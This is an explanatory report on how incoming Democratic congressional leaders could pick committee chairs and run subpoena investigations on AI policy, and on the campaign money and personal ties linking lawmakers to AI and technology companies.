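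Senate chairs, including Judiciary's, generally need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. The Commerce chair may also issue one if the ranking member hasn't objected within 72 hours. The Homeland Security chair only has to give notice and wait 72 hours, and can skip the wait by certifying that the matter is urgent.

Cruz wanted similar freedom at Commerce. By June 2025, nearly every other major investigative committee had adopted its rules, but Commerce had not. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, gives his request as the likely reason. Some Republicans had questioned it, and the old requirement is still in the rules. Committees adopt their rules again at the start of each Congress, usually with small changes, so Democrats could loosen this one in early 2027. If they don't,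 a Democratic chair who wants an AI company's records over Republican objections will need the support of nearly every Democrat on the committee, and one or two reluctant members could block the request.

House chairs can also use depositions, in which committee lawyers question a witness under oath in private. Covington notes that many witnesses agree to a voluntary interview instead. Companies similarly negotiate over documents, knowing they could be subpoenaed.

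A company that refuses outright can seldom get a court to cancel the subpoena before Congress tries to enforce it. Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate*, another law firm's guide, cites the view that there is "virtually no pre-enforcement review" in most circumstances. The chair of a House committee cannot enforce a subpoena alone; only the full House can. It can hold the person who refused in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution, or it can go to court for an order to comply.

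Both routes have problems in 2027. The Justice Department will still answer to Trump and may decline to prosecute. Lawsuits are slow, and a House subpoena expires with the Congress that issued it. The House Judiciary Committee sued to make two Justice Department officials testify about the handling of matters concerning President Biden's son, and dropped the case in May 2025, after Biden had left office. The Senate has had more success against a private company. In 2016 it voted 96 to 0 to enforce a subpoena against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site under investigation over sex trafficking, and a federal judge ordered him to comply. An investigation of AI companies may not have the same support from both parties.

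Committees do not have to announce their subpoenas, so comprehensive counts are not readily available, according to the Congressional Research Service. That makes it difficult to check whether chairs with ties to an industry subpoena it less often than other chairs do.

### The investigations planned for 2027

In the second half of 2026, House Democrats could only ask for hearings and information about AI. Minority members cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. In August, after a series of AI security incidents, Representative Greg Casar and colleagues asked Speaker Johnson for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies under oath. They also put 23 questions to companies in two other letters. In October, Lofgren and other senior Democrats on House committees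 asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. The companies could choose how fully to answer. If Lofgren becomes chair of the Science Committee, as she hopes to, she could repeat the request and enforce it with a subpoena.

By November 24, Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of promised investigations had ten categories, including Elon Musk's companies and the Federal Communications Commission. These promises are statements of intent, some of them only social media posts, and no committee has the staff to pursue them all, so chairs will have to choose. A chair who doesn't want to embarrass a company can avoid investigating it without refusing to, because there will always be another subject that looks more urgent.

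Most recently, Nvidia's board cited input from senior government officials when it reinstated Jensen Huang. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang and the board still owed Congress answers about compliance with export controls, and Garcia objected to any presidential role in the decision. The Republican chairs of the House Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and China committees said the national security questions remained. A spokesperson for the Intelligence Committee said Huang's December 1 interview with the three committees would go ahead.

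The same episode shows the limits of being in the minority. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came off the witness list for a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, could only call publicly for him to testify. A Democratic chair could schedule another hearing and, if Lutnick declined to come, ask the committee to vote for a subpoena.

Banking, which shares responsibility for export controls with House Foreign Affairs, is not one of the seven committees in the table. A promise to keep Big Tech allies from leading the AI committees could therefore leave out the Nvidia investigation, unless Schumer and Jeffries defined "AI committees" broadly.

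## How Democrats choose chairs, and what Schumer and Jeffries can decide

House and Senate Democrats elect the chairs of their standing (permanent) committees after a party steering committee recommends a candidate for each, so neither Jeffries nor Schumer can simply appoint the chairs of the existing AI committees. Both leaders have a lot of influence over the recommendations but much less over the votes that follow. They would have more freedom to choose the chair of a new AI committee, if Congress created one.

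### The House: a recommendation, then a secret ballot

In the House, the party's Steering and Policy Committee recommends chairs. The full Democratic Caucus, made up of all House Democrats, votes on each nominee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025). The House then elects both parties' chairs by a resolution that, by long custom, nobody opposes. The party leader nominates the Rules Committee chair directly, which helps explain why a Speaker has so much control over the floor.

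Steering has up to 63 seats, and Jeffries controls about a third of them. He has a seat himself and appoints as many as 15 other members. On December 2 he also named its three co-chairs: Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida; Nanette Barragán of California, who sits on Energy and Commerce; and Steven Horsford of Nevada (*Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair*, Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, 2026). Another seat goes to the head of the party's House campaign arm, a post Jeffries will fill, according to *Jeffries creates a kitchen Cabinet of close allies* (Solender, 2026). The rest belong mostly to other party leaders and whips, 12 members elected by region, and the top Democrats on six powerful committees. Pallone has one of those six seats as the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, the post for which Steering will recommend a candidate.

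A third of the votes helps a leader get a particular result, but it isn't a majority. Jeffries also casts only one vote himself, whereas a Republican Speaker has four on that party's steering committee.

Solender describes Horsford as a close ally of Jeffries. Horsford co-chairs the Congressional Labor Caucus, whose leaders urged the House Democratic AI Commission in March to oppose preemption. So at least one person near the top of Steering agrees with the signers on a main point.

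Under the caucus rules, Steering should consider merit, length of service on the committee, commitment to the Democratic agenda and the diversity of the caucus, but it does not have to follow seniority. The rules do not list donations or industry ties as factors. When Steering assigns members to committees, it may not discriminate by previous occupation, so it could not keep a former technology executive off a committee for that reason alone.

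"Commitment to the Democratic agenda" is the criterion closest to what the groups want. A member of Steering could argue that strong AI safeguards are part of that agenda and that a particular candidate does not support them. But the party would first have to agree on a position on AI. The commission was due to propose one by the end of the year, so the lawmakers whom the January signers criticized might write the standard for judging candidates.

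Returning chairs have extra protection. A rival can challenge one in the caucus vote only if at least 14 members of Steering voted for someone else, or if 50 House Democrats ask in writing for more nominations. Otherwise the caucus votes yes or no on the incumbent alone. An older edition of the House Democrats' rules, *Rules of the Democratic Caucus* (2020), counts ranking members as chairs for this purpose. If that definition still applies, Pallone, Lofgren, Raskin and Garcia have the same protection this winter, although none is a chair now.

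The signers' allies in the House could force an open contest for any of these posts without help from Jeffries. They would need fifty signatures, less than a fifth of the caucus of 259, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus alone has almost 100 members. But they would have to sign the request, and if they lost, the chair they had tried to remove would decide what happened to their bills for the next two years. They would also need a candidate who already serves on the committee.

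Both Steering and the caucus vote on chairs by secret ballot unless a majority decides otherwise. Outsiders also cannot get Steering's journal and written rules, because federal public records law does not cover Congress, as Truthout's *Secretive House Caucus Is Appointing Corporate Democrats to Key Committee Seats* notes. Jeffries could work quietly against a candidate and the groups might never know. He could also tell them he had tried and failed, and they could not check. The secrecy also limits Jeffries, because he cannot punish members for votes he cannot see.

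He may have more say over subcommittee chairs. The Energy and Commerce subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade gets most consumer protection bills, and its top Democrat, Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, is retiring. Members bid for such posts in order of seniority and the committee's Democrats vote on the bids, but on Energy and Commerce, Steering must also approve the choice. Nancy Pelosi, then minority leader, got that rule adopted in 2004. According to Roll Call's *Rules Change Passes* (2004), its backers wanted members in key posts to be accountable to the party, while opponents feared it would strengthen Pelosi, who appointed many of Steering's members. Demand Progress asked the leaders to give "key committee roles" to supporters of strong safeguards, which would include subcommittee chairs. Blocking a bid for an empty post is also much easier than removing Pallone or Lofgren.

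### Four contests over seniority

House Democrats usually give their top post on a committee to the most senior member who wants it. The table shows four of the contests since 2008 for that post on Energy and Commerce or Oversight, which both handle AI. The first was for chair, and the other three were for ranking member.

| Contest | More senior candidate | Less senior candidate | Steering vote | Caucus vote |
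| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy and Commerce, 2008 | John Dingell | Henry Waxman | Waxman, 25–22 | Waxman, 137–122 |
| Energy and Commerce, 2014 | Frank Pallone | Anna Eshoo | Eshoo, 30–19 | Pallone, 100–90 |
| Oversight, 2024 | Gerry Connolly | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Connolly, 34–27 | Connolly, 131–84 |
| Oversight, 2025 | Stephen Lynch | Robert Garcia | Garcia, with 33 of 61 votes in a field of four | Garcia, 150–63 |

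The 2008 contest is the best precedent for the letter because Democrats removed a chair whose closeness to a regulated industry was a large part of the case against him. Dingell, from Michigan, had been the committee's top Democrat since 1981 and was the car industry's most powerful friend in Congress. Waxman, a Californian who had fought him for years over air pollution, argued that President-elect Obama's climate and health bills needed a different chair. Pelosi, by then Speaker, stayed officially neutral, but Waxman was her ally, one of her closest lieutenants campaigned for him, and many members took her silence as approval.

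However, Waxman won by only 15 votes, even though he was second in seniority on the committee and had served 34 years in the House.

Six years later Waxman retired, and Pelosi openly backed Eshoo, a friend who represented part of Silicon Valley, to succeed him as the committee's top Democrat. The Steering Committee recommended Eshoo, but the full caucus chose Pallone because he had more seniority. He still holds the post, which is the most important one in the House for AI. Pelosi's defeat suggests that Jeffries could have trouble replacing him.

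Wu (2024) noted in *Jeffries Announces Steering Co-Chairs* that seats on Steering were more valuable than usual that winter because the 2024 Oversight contest was one of several. Jeffries did not publicly take a side. Pelosi, no longer leader, called colleagues on behalf of Connolly, who was 74 and had recently announced that he had cancer. Ocasio-Cortez was far better known outside Congress and had the support of much of the organized left. She won 44% of the votes in Steering but only 39% in the caucus. The kind of outside enthusiasm the November coalition can supply evidently counted for little in a secret ballot among colleagues.

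Connolly died in May 2025, and a month later the caucus gave his post to Garcia, who was in his second term, over Lynch, who had been in the House since 2001. Raskin also replaced a more senior colleague, Jerry Nadler, who gave up the top Democratic seat on Judiciary in December 2024 after Raskin announced a challenge. So two of the four House Democrats in line for the main AI committees got their current posts ahead of more senior members.

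In each case, a well-liked colleague on the same committee wanted the job and asked members for their votes one by one. A leader can encourage or discourage such a candidate and can influence Steering. But without such a candidate, even a leader who fully agreed with the groups' request would have nobody to put forward.

### The Senate: seniority and private conversations

Senate Democrats follow seniority more closely. Their leader appoints a steering committee, which draws up a list of chairs for the caucus to approve. Each chair normally goes to the Democrat with the longest continuous service on that committee, among those who want the job and are not keeping a chair elsewhere. The party reviewed its rules on chairs in 2022 and changed little, according to Roll Call's *Senate Democrats largely keep gavel rules intact* (2022).

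Unlike House Democrats, Senate Democrats do not publish their rules for choosing chairs, so it is harder to tell how a senator could contest one. In 1975 they agreed to hold a secret ballot on any nominee if a fifth of the caucus asked for it. If that rule still applies, 12 of the 56 members of the incoming caucus could force a vote.

Such votes have rarely removed anyone. In 2008 Joe Lieberman of Connecticut, an independent who caucused with the Democrats, campaigned for the Republican presidential candidate. The Democratic caucus still voted 42 to 13 to let him remain chair of Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which is now one of the AI committees. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, did not want to lose Lieberman's vote in the Senate by driving him out. A senator who accepted help from an AI super PAC would offend the party much less than Lieberman did.

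Private pressure has worked better. In October 2020, liberal groups demanded that Dianne Feinstein of California give up the top Democratic seat on Judiciary after she praised the Republican chair's handling of a Supreme Court confirmation hearing. Schumer told reporters he had had a long and serious talk with her. A month later she announced she would not seek the post again, and the caucus chose Dick Durbin, the more senior candidate, over Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, whom many progressives preferred. Outside groups can apparently get a senior senator replaced if the leader agrees with them and the senator agrees to go. But Feinstein's age and health had worried colleagues for some time, so the campaign may only have hastened a change already coming.

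Durbin's retirement opens the top Democratic post at Judiciary. Whitehouse is next in seniority on the outgoing committee's roster, but he is already the top Democrat on Environment and Public Works and would have to choose between the two. At Homeland Security, where Gary Peters is leaving, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire is next. Schumer would not have to remove anyone from either post, but he would have to pass over a senior colleague if he wanted someone else. Cantwell is in a stronger position at Commerce because she already leads the committee's Democrats.

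### Schumer keeps his post

The groups wrote to Schumer before anyone had announced a challenge to him for leader. Van Hollen entered the race a week later, on November 12, arguing that voters had "called for change" (Radcliffe, 2026, *Chuck Schumer faces Senate majority challenge from Van Hollen*). It was the first contest for Senate Democratic leader in decades, according to PBS News' *Schumer and Van Hollen face off in secret vote* (2026). In the last one, in 1994, Tom Daschle beat Chris Dodd by one vote.

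Schumer won re-election as Senate Democratic leader on December 1 by 38 votes to 12, according to two people in the room whom NBC News quoted. The count is unofficial and leaves six of the 56 members unaccounted for, too few to change the result. Xinhua's *Chuck Schumer re-elected as Senate Democratic leader in closed-door meeting* (2026) relayed the figures and noted that his allies credited him with the size of the new majority.

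AI was a minor theme of the contest. Van Hollen and Schumer mostly agreed on the issues, and Van Hollen mainly argued that the party needed a new face. His public supporters included Bernie Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed, who had campaigned for some of the strictest limits on AI. Progressive groups also backed him publicly, and a grassroots backlash against Schumer led to thousands of calls to senators' offices, according to the Associated Press account published by MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

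According to the same account, some senators withheld public support from Schumer while they negotiated over committee assignments or leadership posts, which suggests that the leader has a say in assignments. He may therefore have promised some of them before he won, and the senators he needed in November had more to offer him than the groups did. He has also just defeated a rival whom many progressive organizations supported, so he has little reason to feel indebted to them. He could still grant part of their request to make peace.

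### What remained open in early December

The House process had barely begun when Jeffries named Steering's co-chairs. The new House must elect its standing committees within seven days of convening on January 3, so the party has until about January 10. Two years ago the caucus chose its ranking members on December 17, and the New Democrat Coalition welcomed the results that day in *New Dem Chair-Elect Schneider Congratulates Democratic Committee Leaders for 119th Congress* (2024). A similar date this year would give the signers less than two weeks before the choice is made.

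As of December 5, there was no public list of candidates for the AI-related chairs. The sitting ranking members are the favorites, and Lofgren has made clear she wants to lead Science. Before the election, PBS News' *Time for term limits?* (2026) predicted that many of the people who had led the party's legislative work for a decade or more would be in charge of a Democratic House.

A change in the caucus rules could disrupt that. A panel led by Mike Levin of California was due to meet on December 4 to consider several changes, including term limits for committee leaders, according to a Semafor report excerpted in Political Wire's *Democrats Inch Closer to Committee Term Limits* (2026). The panel only makes recommendations, and the full caucus decides. The panel's conclusions were not public by December 5.

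House Republicans limit their committee leaders to three consecutive two-year terms. If Democrats adopted that limit and counted past service, including years as ranking member, Pallone would have to step down, because he has led the Democrats on Energy and Commerce since 2015. Lofgren, who is finishing her second term as the top Democrat on Science, could stay, as could Raskin and Garcia. But the January signers criticized Lofgren, not Pallone. Term limits would bring turnover regardless of whether a leader is a friend or critic of the technology industry.

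The Congressional Black Caucus has long been the chief defender of seniority among House Democrats. Seniority has kept party leaders from passing over Black members with safe seats and long service. *Politico* reported in November that calls for generational change were now coming from inside the caucus, according to Political Wire's *Black Caucus Rift Grows Over Seniority Rules* (2026). If caucus members no longer vote together on seniority, a challenge to a senior chair becomes easier. But if Jeffries, himself a member, backed a challenge, he would still be taking a side in a dispute among his own supporters.

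An older proposal might suit the signers better than term limits. In 2022 John Larson of Connecticut wanted the caucus to require chairs to hold a markup on any bill that a majority of House Democrats cosponsored. Roll Call reported that he did so partly because the leadership had refused to take up his Social Security bill. With 259 Democrats, 130 cosponsors would be enough to force a markup of an AI bill over a chair's objections. The rule would limit any chair's power to ignore bills, without anyone having to decide who counts as a Big Tech ally. It wouldn't affect investigations, though, and a hostile chair could still offer a weaker text at the markup.

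### A new committee would give the leaders more freedom

The Speaker appoints the members of House select committees, including those from the other party, usually on the minority leader's recommendation. Unlike with standing committees, Steering does not nominate anyone and the caucus does not vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, caucus rules only encourage the Speaker to give "due consideration" to all members who express interest. Appointments last for one Congress, so returning members have no claim to a seat.

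The resolution that created the House's select committee on competition with China let the Speaker fill 13 of its 24 seats and designate the chair. Under similar terms, Jeffries could choose the chair of an AI committee himself. He could not then blame the caucus or the seniority system for the choice, and the groups could judge him by it.

Pelosi took this route in 2007, when she wanted faster action on climate change and Dingell still ran Energy and Commerce. She created a select committee on global warming and made Ed Markey, then a House member, its chair. Dingell objected loudly. The committee could hold hearings but not write bills, so he kept control of the legislation and lost it only after Waxman defeated him for the chair the next year. Activists later demanded that a new climate committee exclude anyone who took fossil fuel money. House Democrats created one in 2019, but it also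 could not write bills.

An AI committee would probably meet the same resistance. Seven standing committees already do most of the domestic work on AI, and each chair would lose some authority if the new committee could report legislation. The easiest way to win their consent would be to limit it to investigating and making recommendations. Jeffries could then appoint a chair the signers admire, while the existing chairs kept deciding which AI bills reached the floor. Hearings and subpoenas would still be useful in 2027, when a presidential veto is likely to stop most AI bills.

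In his letter, Senator Hickenlooper asks the next Senate majority leader to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). His accompanying list of policies includes outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyber and biological risks, and perhaps a ban on recursive self-improvement. He does not say whether the committee could write bills or who would choose its chair.

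The Senate would settle both questions in the resolution creating the committee. One model is the Senate's permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which can report legislation and whose chair the majority leader selects. If Schumer copied that arrangement, he could pass over every senator with a seniority claim. But opponents can filibuster the resolution, so the 56 Democrats would probably need four Republicans, who might ask for a weaker committee or an equal number of seats in return.

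The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, prefers a joint committee of both chambers. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents the committee as a response to the danger of automated AI research and development, in which AI systems improve AI. That concern is narrower than the groups' wish for safeguards on AI in general, and a committee built around it might do little about discrimination or consumer protection.

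Party leaders have had great freedom over such bodies in the past. When Congress set up a joint select committee to reduce the deficit in 2011, it promised the committee's bill a vote without amendments. Each of the four party leaders appointed three of the 12 members, who could not agree on a bill. Each party held half the seats, so either could block a proposal. An AI committee built the same way would let Republican leaders block anything a carefully chosen Democratic co-chair proposed. Both chambers would also have to agree to create it.

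The new House AI caucus has much less power than either proposed committee would. It is a voluntary group of lawmakers with a common interest, unlike the Democratic Caucus, which elects chairs. Its members can invite speakers, share ideas and agree to support a bill, but the group cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, and House rules do not let it have its own budget or staff. If someone the groups call a Big Tech ally led it, the direct effect on legislation would be small. The House Democratic AI Commission also lacks formal power, but it has a better chance of influencing the party's position because Jeffries picked its leaders and asked for its advice.

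### The closed forums of 2023

Giving the leaders more freedom helps the signers only if the leaders share their aims. Schumer could run the 2023 AI Insight Forums as he wanted because he designed them himself, outside the committee system, but few of the people now asking him for safeguards liked the result.

Hickok and Rotenberg object mainly to the secrecy of Schumer's nine forums, which were closed to the public and the press. Before the forums began, the two had joined the youth group Encode Justice in writing to ask him to open the meetings, publish the briefing materials and hear from people harmed by badly designed AI systems. Hickok and Rotenberg supported his wish for bipartisan legislation, but they write that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of the discussions. The report that followed emphasized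 funding for AI and contained little about guardrails.

Schumer defended the closed meetings by arguing that senators had a lot to learn quickly and that people speak more frankly without cameras. The guests also included critics of the industry, such as Haven, and labor and civil rights leaders. But without a public transcript, nobody outside the room can check whether an executive who now opposes mandatory testing told senators something different in 2023. Rotenberg, who testified before the 9/11 Commission, points out that even that inquiry held public hearings on national security.

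Hickok and Rotenberg also think the closed meetings helped kill AI bills on election deception, high-risk systems and personal data, because the press and the public didn't understand the proposals well. That is harder to accept. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and Republicans controlled the House anyway. Even after years of public hearings on children's online safety, attended by grieving parents, the House never voted on the bill the Senate had passed 91 to 3 in July 2024.

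Open hearings would still give the groups some protection if they lose the argument over chairs. Senate committees must meet in public unless their members vote to close a session for one of a few listed reasons, such as national security. A chair with friends in the industry can choose sympathetic witnesses, but the other senators can question them on the record. The leader who organizes a private forum decides whether outsiders learn what the witnesses said.

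## The industry ties at issue, and what the lawmakers say

Critics apply the label "Big Tech ally" to lawmakers with very different connections to the industry. Jeffries' campaign takes money from technology companies' PACs, Schumer's daughter works for OpenAI, and Gottheimer owns millions of dollars of Microsoft stock. The table groups these ties by how directly they link a lawmaker to a company and by who controls them.

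| Kind of tie | How direct it is | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate PAC gift | A company's fund pays the candidate's campaign | The candidate, who can refuse or return it |
| Executive's donation | A person pays the campaign, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the company | The candidate, who can refuse or return it |
| Super PAC advertising | No money reaches the candidate | The super PAC and its donors |
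| Undisclosed money to a party-aligned group | The money helps the party, and the lawmaker only indirectly | The group, though party leaders may have influence over it |
| Former aide who lobbies | A company pays for the aide's knowledge and contacts | The aide and the client, though the lawmaker can refuse meetings |
| Relative's job | A company employs someone close to the lawmaker | The relative and the employer, though the lawmaker can stay out of related decisions |
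| Shares | The lawmaker gains when the company does | The lawmaker, who can sell |
| Votes, bills and statements | These are the lawmaker's own conduct | The lawmaker |

Candidates have slightly more influence over super PACs than the table suggests. The law forbids private coordination but allows public hints. Valerie Foushee's campaign posted a web page stating that Democratic voters in her district "need to see on TV" that she votes for progressive values, followed by points in her favor. The page does not mention a super PAC, but campaigns of both parties publish this kind of wording, which campaign lawyers call redboxing, so that friendly groups can turn it into advertisements. A candidate who does this invites outside help, but not from any particular donor.

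### Jeffries and the other House leaders

Using Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, Ecarma lists seven corporate PACs that gave to Jeffries' campaign committee. The Amazon, Dell and Microsoft PACs gave $10,000 each, the legal limit for a campaign. The Blue Origin, Oracle and Skydance PACs gave $5,000 each, and Meta's gave $3,000.

The seven gifts total $48,000, or $38,000 without Blue Origin, which mainly builds rockets, and Skydance, a media company. A House party leader's campaign committee normally raises well over $5 million in two years, so the gifts are probably less than 1% of what Jeffries' committee took in. Returning them would hardly affect his campaign, so if he wants to offer the groups a concession, refusing corporate PAC money would cost him little.

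Two executives gave him a total of $151,300, more than three times the total from the seven PACs. Mehdi Alhassani, head of government affairs at Palantir, gave $7,000 to the campaign committee and $44,300 to two other funds, which Jeffries uses to support fellow Democrats. Brian Schimpf, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, gave $100,000 to another fund, the Jeffries Battleground Protection Fund. Donors can write such large checks because a joint fundraising committee divides the money among several campaigns and party committees, each with its own legal limit.

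Jeffries' seat in Brooklyn is safe, so money for his colleagues is probably worth more to him than money for his own campaign. It helps his party win a majority and gives the members who benefit a reason to support him. Ecarma reports that two Democratic lawmakers returned part of Alhassani's donations early last year, when Palantir faced criticism for its work on immigration raids, but that Jeffries' funds kept theirs. Jeffries could have turned this money down, which he couldn't do with a super PAC's advertisements.

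The largest sum is the $10 million that Meta reportedly gave to the two groups tied to the Democratic leadership, more than 200 times the seven PAC gifts combined. Ecarma does not say how the two groups divided it, so the full amount should not be counted as support for Jeffries. Meta gave the same amount to Republican groups, which suggests that it wanted good relations with whoever won. Other companies may have made similar gifts that no newspaper has reported.

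Jeffries also met technology donors near San Francisco in February 2025 and returned to Silicon Valley that summer to meet with leading companies. *Politico* reported that at the February event he promised Democrats would fight Trump by moving to the center. Critics see these meetings as courting the industry, though raising money from wealthy donors is part of a party leader's job, and many of the Democratic Party's wealthy donors live in the area.

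The other House Democratic leaders have similar donors. Katherine Clark of Massachusetts, who is in line for the second-ranking post, received contributions from the same six companies that Ecarma names as Jeffries's donors: Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google, Microsoft and Dell. Pete Aguilar of California, who is running unopposed for whip, received money from those six and from SpaceX and Palantir. If taking corporate PAC money from technology companies makes someone a Big Tech ally, all three top House Democrats qualify, including the one the groups asked to keep such allies out. The groups presumably had a narrower definition in mind.

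Jeffries has not publicly responded to Ecarma's figures. The best evidence in his favor is his promise to investigate Nvidia, but Nvidia is not on Ecarma's list. An investigation of Microsoft or Amazon would be a better test of whether Jeffries will use his power against his own donors.

### Schumer's daughter and former aides

Jessica Schumer focuses on state policy at OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). She previously ran Amazon's public policy work in New York and was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. That experience is normal for the position, so her family name need not explain the hiring. In the same round of hiring, OpenAI added a Republican who had worked for the speaker of the Georgia House.

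Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project described her job as helping OpenAI obtain taxpayers' money, which goes beyond Axios' description. Even so, state policy has some connection to her father's work. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wants large states to adopt similar AI laws that together serve as a national standard. OpenAI would have less need for Congress to preempt state laws if that works, and more if it fails. A majority leader therefore affects the value of his daughter's work when he decides when preemption gets a vote.

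Axios published no comment from Schumer, and no public explanation from him had emerged by early December. He cannot tell an adult daughter where to work, but he could say whether he discusses AI legislation with her, or whether anyone else in his office handles matters that directly affect OpenAI.

Schumer's former aides have closer links to federal lobbying. Reggie Babin, once his chief counsel, began lobbying for OpenAI through the firm Akin Gump on November 21, 2023, according to a filing reported by Bloomberg Law. Schumer was then still holding the AI Insight Forums, which ended the next month. Babin now leads the firm's AI practice. Another former aide, Matt Fuentes, has lobbied on health insurers' use of AI to decide which treatments need advance approval, according to Jacobin's *Chuck Schumer’s Former Aides Now Lobby for Corporate America* (2026). His clients on that subject include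 UnitedHealth, which faces a lawsuit alleging that it used an algorithm to deny care to older patients.

Jacobin found more than a thousand lobbying reports since the start of 2025 that name former Schumer staff, and far fewer that name Van Hollen's. A count that high can come from a small number of lobbyists, because firms file a report for each client every quarter. Fifteen former aides with ten clients each would produce 1,050 reports in seven quarters. Many of the clients are banks, drugmakers and insurers. Schumer has also been in Congress more than 20 years longer than Van Hollen and has had a leader's larger staff, so he would have many former aides even if he had never taken an interest in their careers.

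Hauser argues that Schumer did take an interest. He told Jacobin that former aides stay close to Schumer and advise his current staff, sometimes only on how to handle him. That makes them valuable to companies looking for a lobbyist. Hauser's account is plausible, but it describes only access, and Schumer's staff also hear from unions and consumer groups.

Josh Vlasto, a former Schumer aide, runs the electoral group LTF with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Nothing in that report suggests that Schumer has any say in what LTF does.

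Schumer has recently made decisions the industry disliked. He voted with 98 other senators to remove the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and Hendrix and Jackson list him and Jeffries among the Democrats who responded to Nvidia's reinstatement of Huang. Neither was a difficult choice for a Democrat. He will face a harder one if a committee reports an AI bill that OpenAI opposes and he has to decide whether it gets a vote.

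### Who funds Leading the Future, and which Democrats it backed

Three households supplied more than nine-tenths of LTF's money. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife together gave another $25 million. The network raised about $81 million in all, according to *Leading the Future*, a Tech Influence Watch page that tracks campaign filings. Smaller donors include the investor Ronald Conway, who gave $500,000.

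The network copies Fairshake, which cryptocurrency companies built for the 2024 elections, and Vlasto works with both. LTF passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to disclose its donors.

Tech Influence Watch counts $37.3 million in LTF spending for or against candidates in 50 races. Half went to supporting Republicans and 28%, or $10.3 million, to supporting Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million went to opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, in a New York primary.

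The Democrats LTF spent the most to support were Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois ($1.4 million), Ben McAdams of Utah, Melissa Bean of Illinois and Ritchie Torres of New York (about $1.1 million each). The first three are former House members who were trying to return, and none could expect to lead a committee in 2027 even if they won. LTF spent most of its Democratic money on candidates whose votes it might want in the future, and very little on people who might become chairs next month.

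The sums are smaller for Gottheimer, whom LTF also endorsed. Molly White's *Election results* reports $512,385 in super PAC support for him and $105,100 in direct contributions. Her figures combine AI and cryptocurrency donors, so LTF's share may be much lower. For example, she reports $2.8 million in super PAC support for Torres, but only about $1.1 million of it came from LTF's network.

The filings also don't fully show where the money went. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that seeks stricter campaign finance rules, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had routed over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026). If the complaint is right, voters can see which candidate the super PACs supported but not who made the advertisements or what each firm received. The FEC often takes years to decide such complaints.

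### Money from an AI company that wants regulation

LTF's main opponent, Public First, also depends on AI money, with significant backing from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, on the condition that it not use the money for elections. The condition has a limited effect because a gift for other purposes lets a group spend more of its other funds on campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period.

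The two networks' biggest fight was over Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models. LTF spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

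Both networks would accept a federal law in place of state laws, but they disagree about how strict it must be. LTF supported the RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, according to an article that Ted Lieu's office posted. Public First Action has fought attempts to preempt state laws, but its leader, Brad Carson, accepts preemption as part of a "comprehensive federal approach".

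Critics of the industry disagree about Public First. Those who judge lawmakers by their policies would welcome its help for candidates who want binding rules, while those worried about corporate power would object to an AI company choosing the rules its competitors must follow. The Revolving Door Project takes the second view. It counts 14 former Biden administration officials at Anthropic and rejects the company's image as the ethical alternative to its rivals.

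Large totals for "AI money" usually hide this division. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and undisclosed-money groups at over $180 million. Because that total includes Anthropic as well as OpenAI's executives, it is a fair measure of the industry's spending to influence elections but a poor one of its spending against regulation.

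The spending did not buy many victories in November. LTF's network lost its most expensive general election race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that the network spent most of its other general election money on safe seats. It cannot claim to have elected candidates who were sure to win, though they may still be grateful for its support.

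### The five leaders of the AI commission

In September Goldstein reviewed campaign finance records for the investigative newsroom The Lever and found that the commission's five leaders had received outsized support this election cycle from super PACs, executives and investors linked to AI. To him, the money seemed intended to shape the party's policy. His category of AI-linked donors includes people who want different policies.

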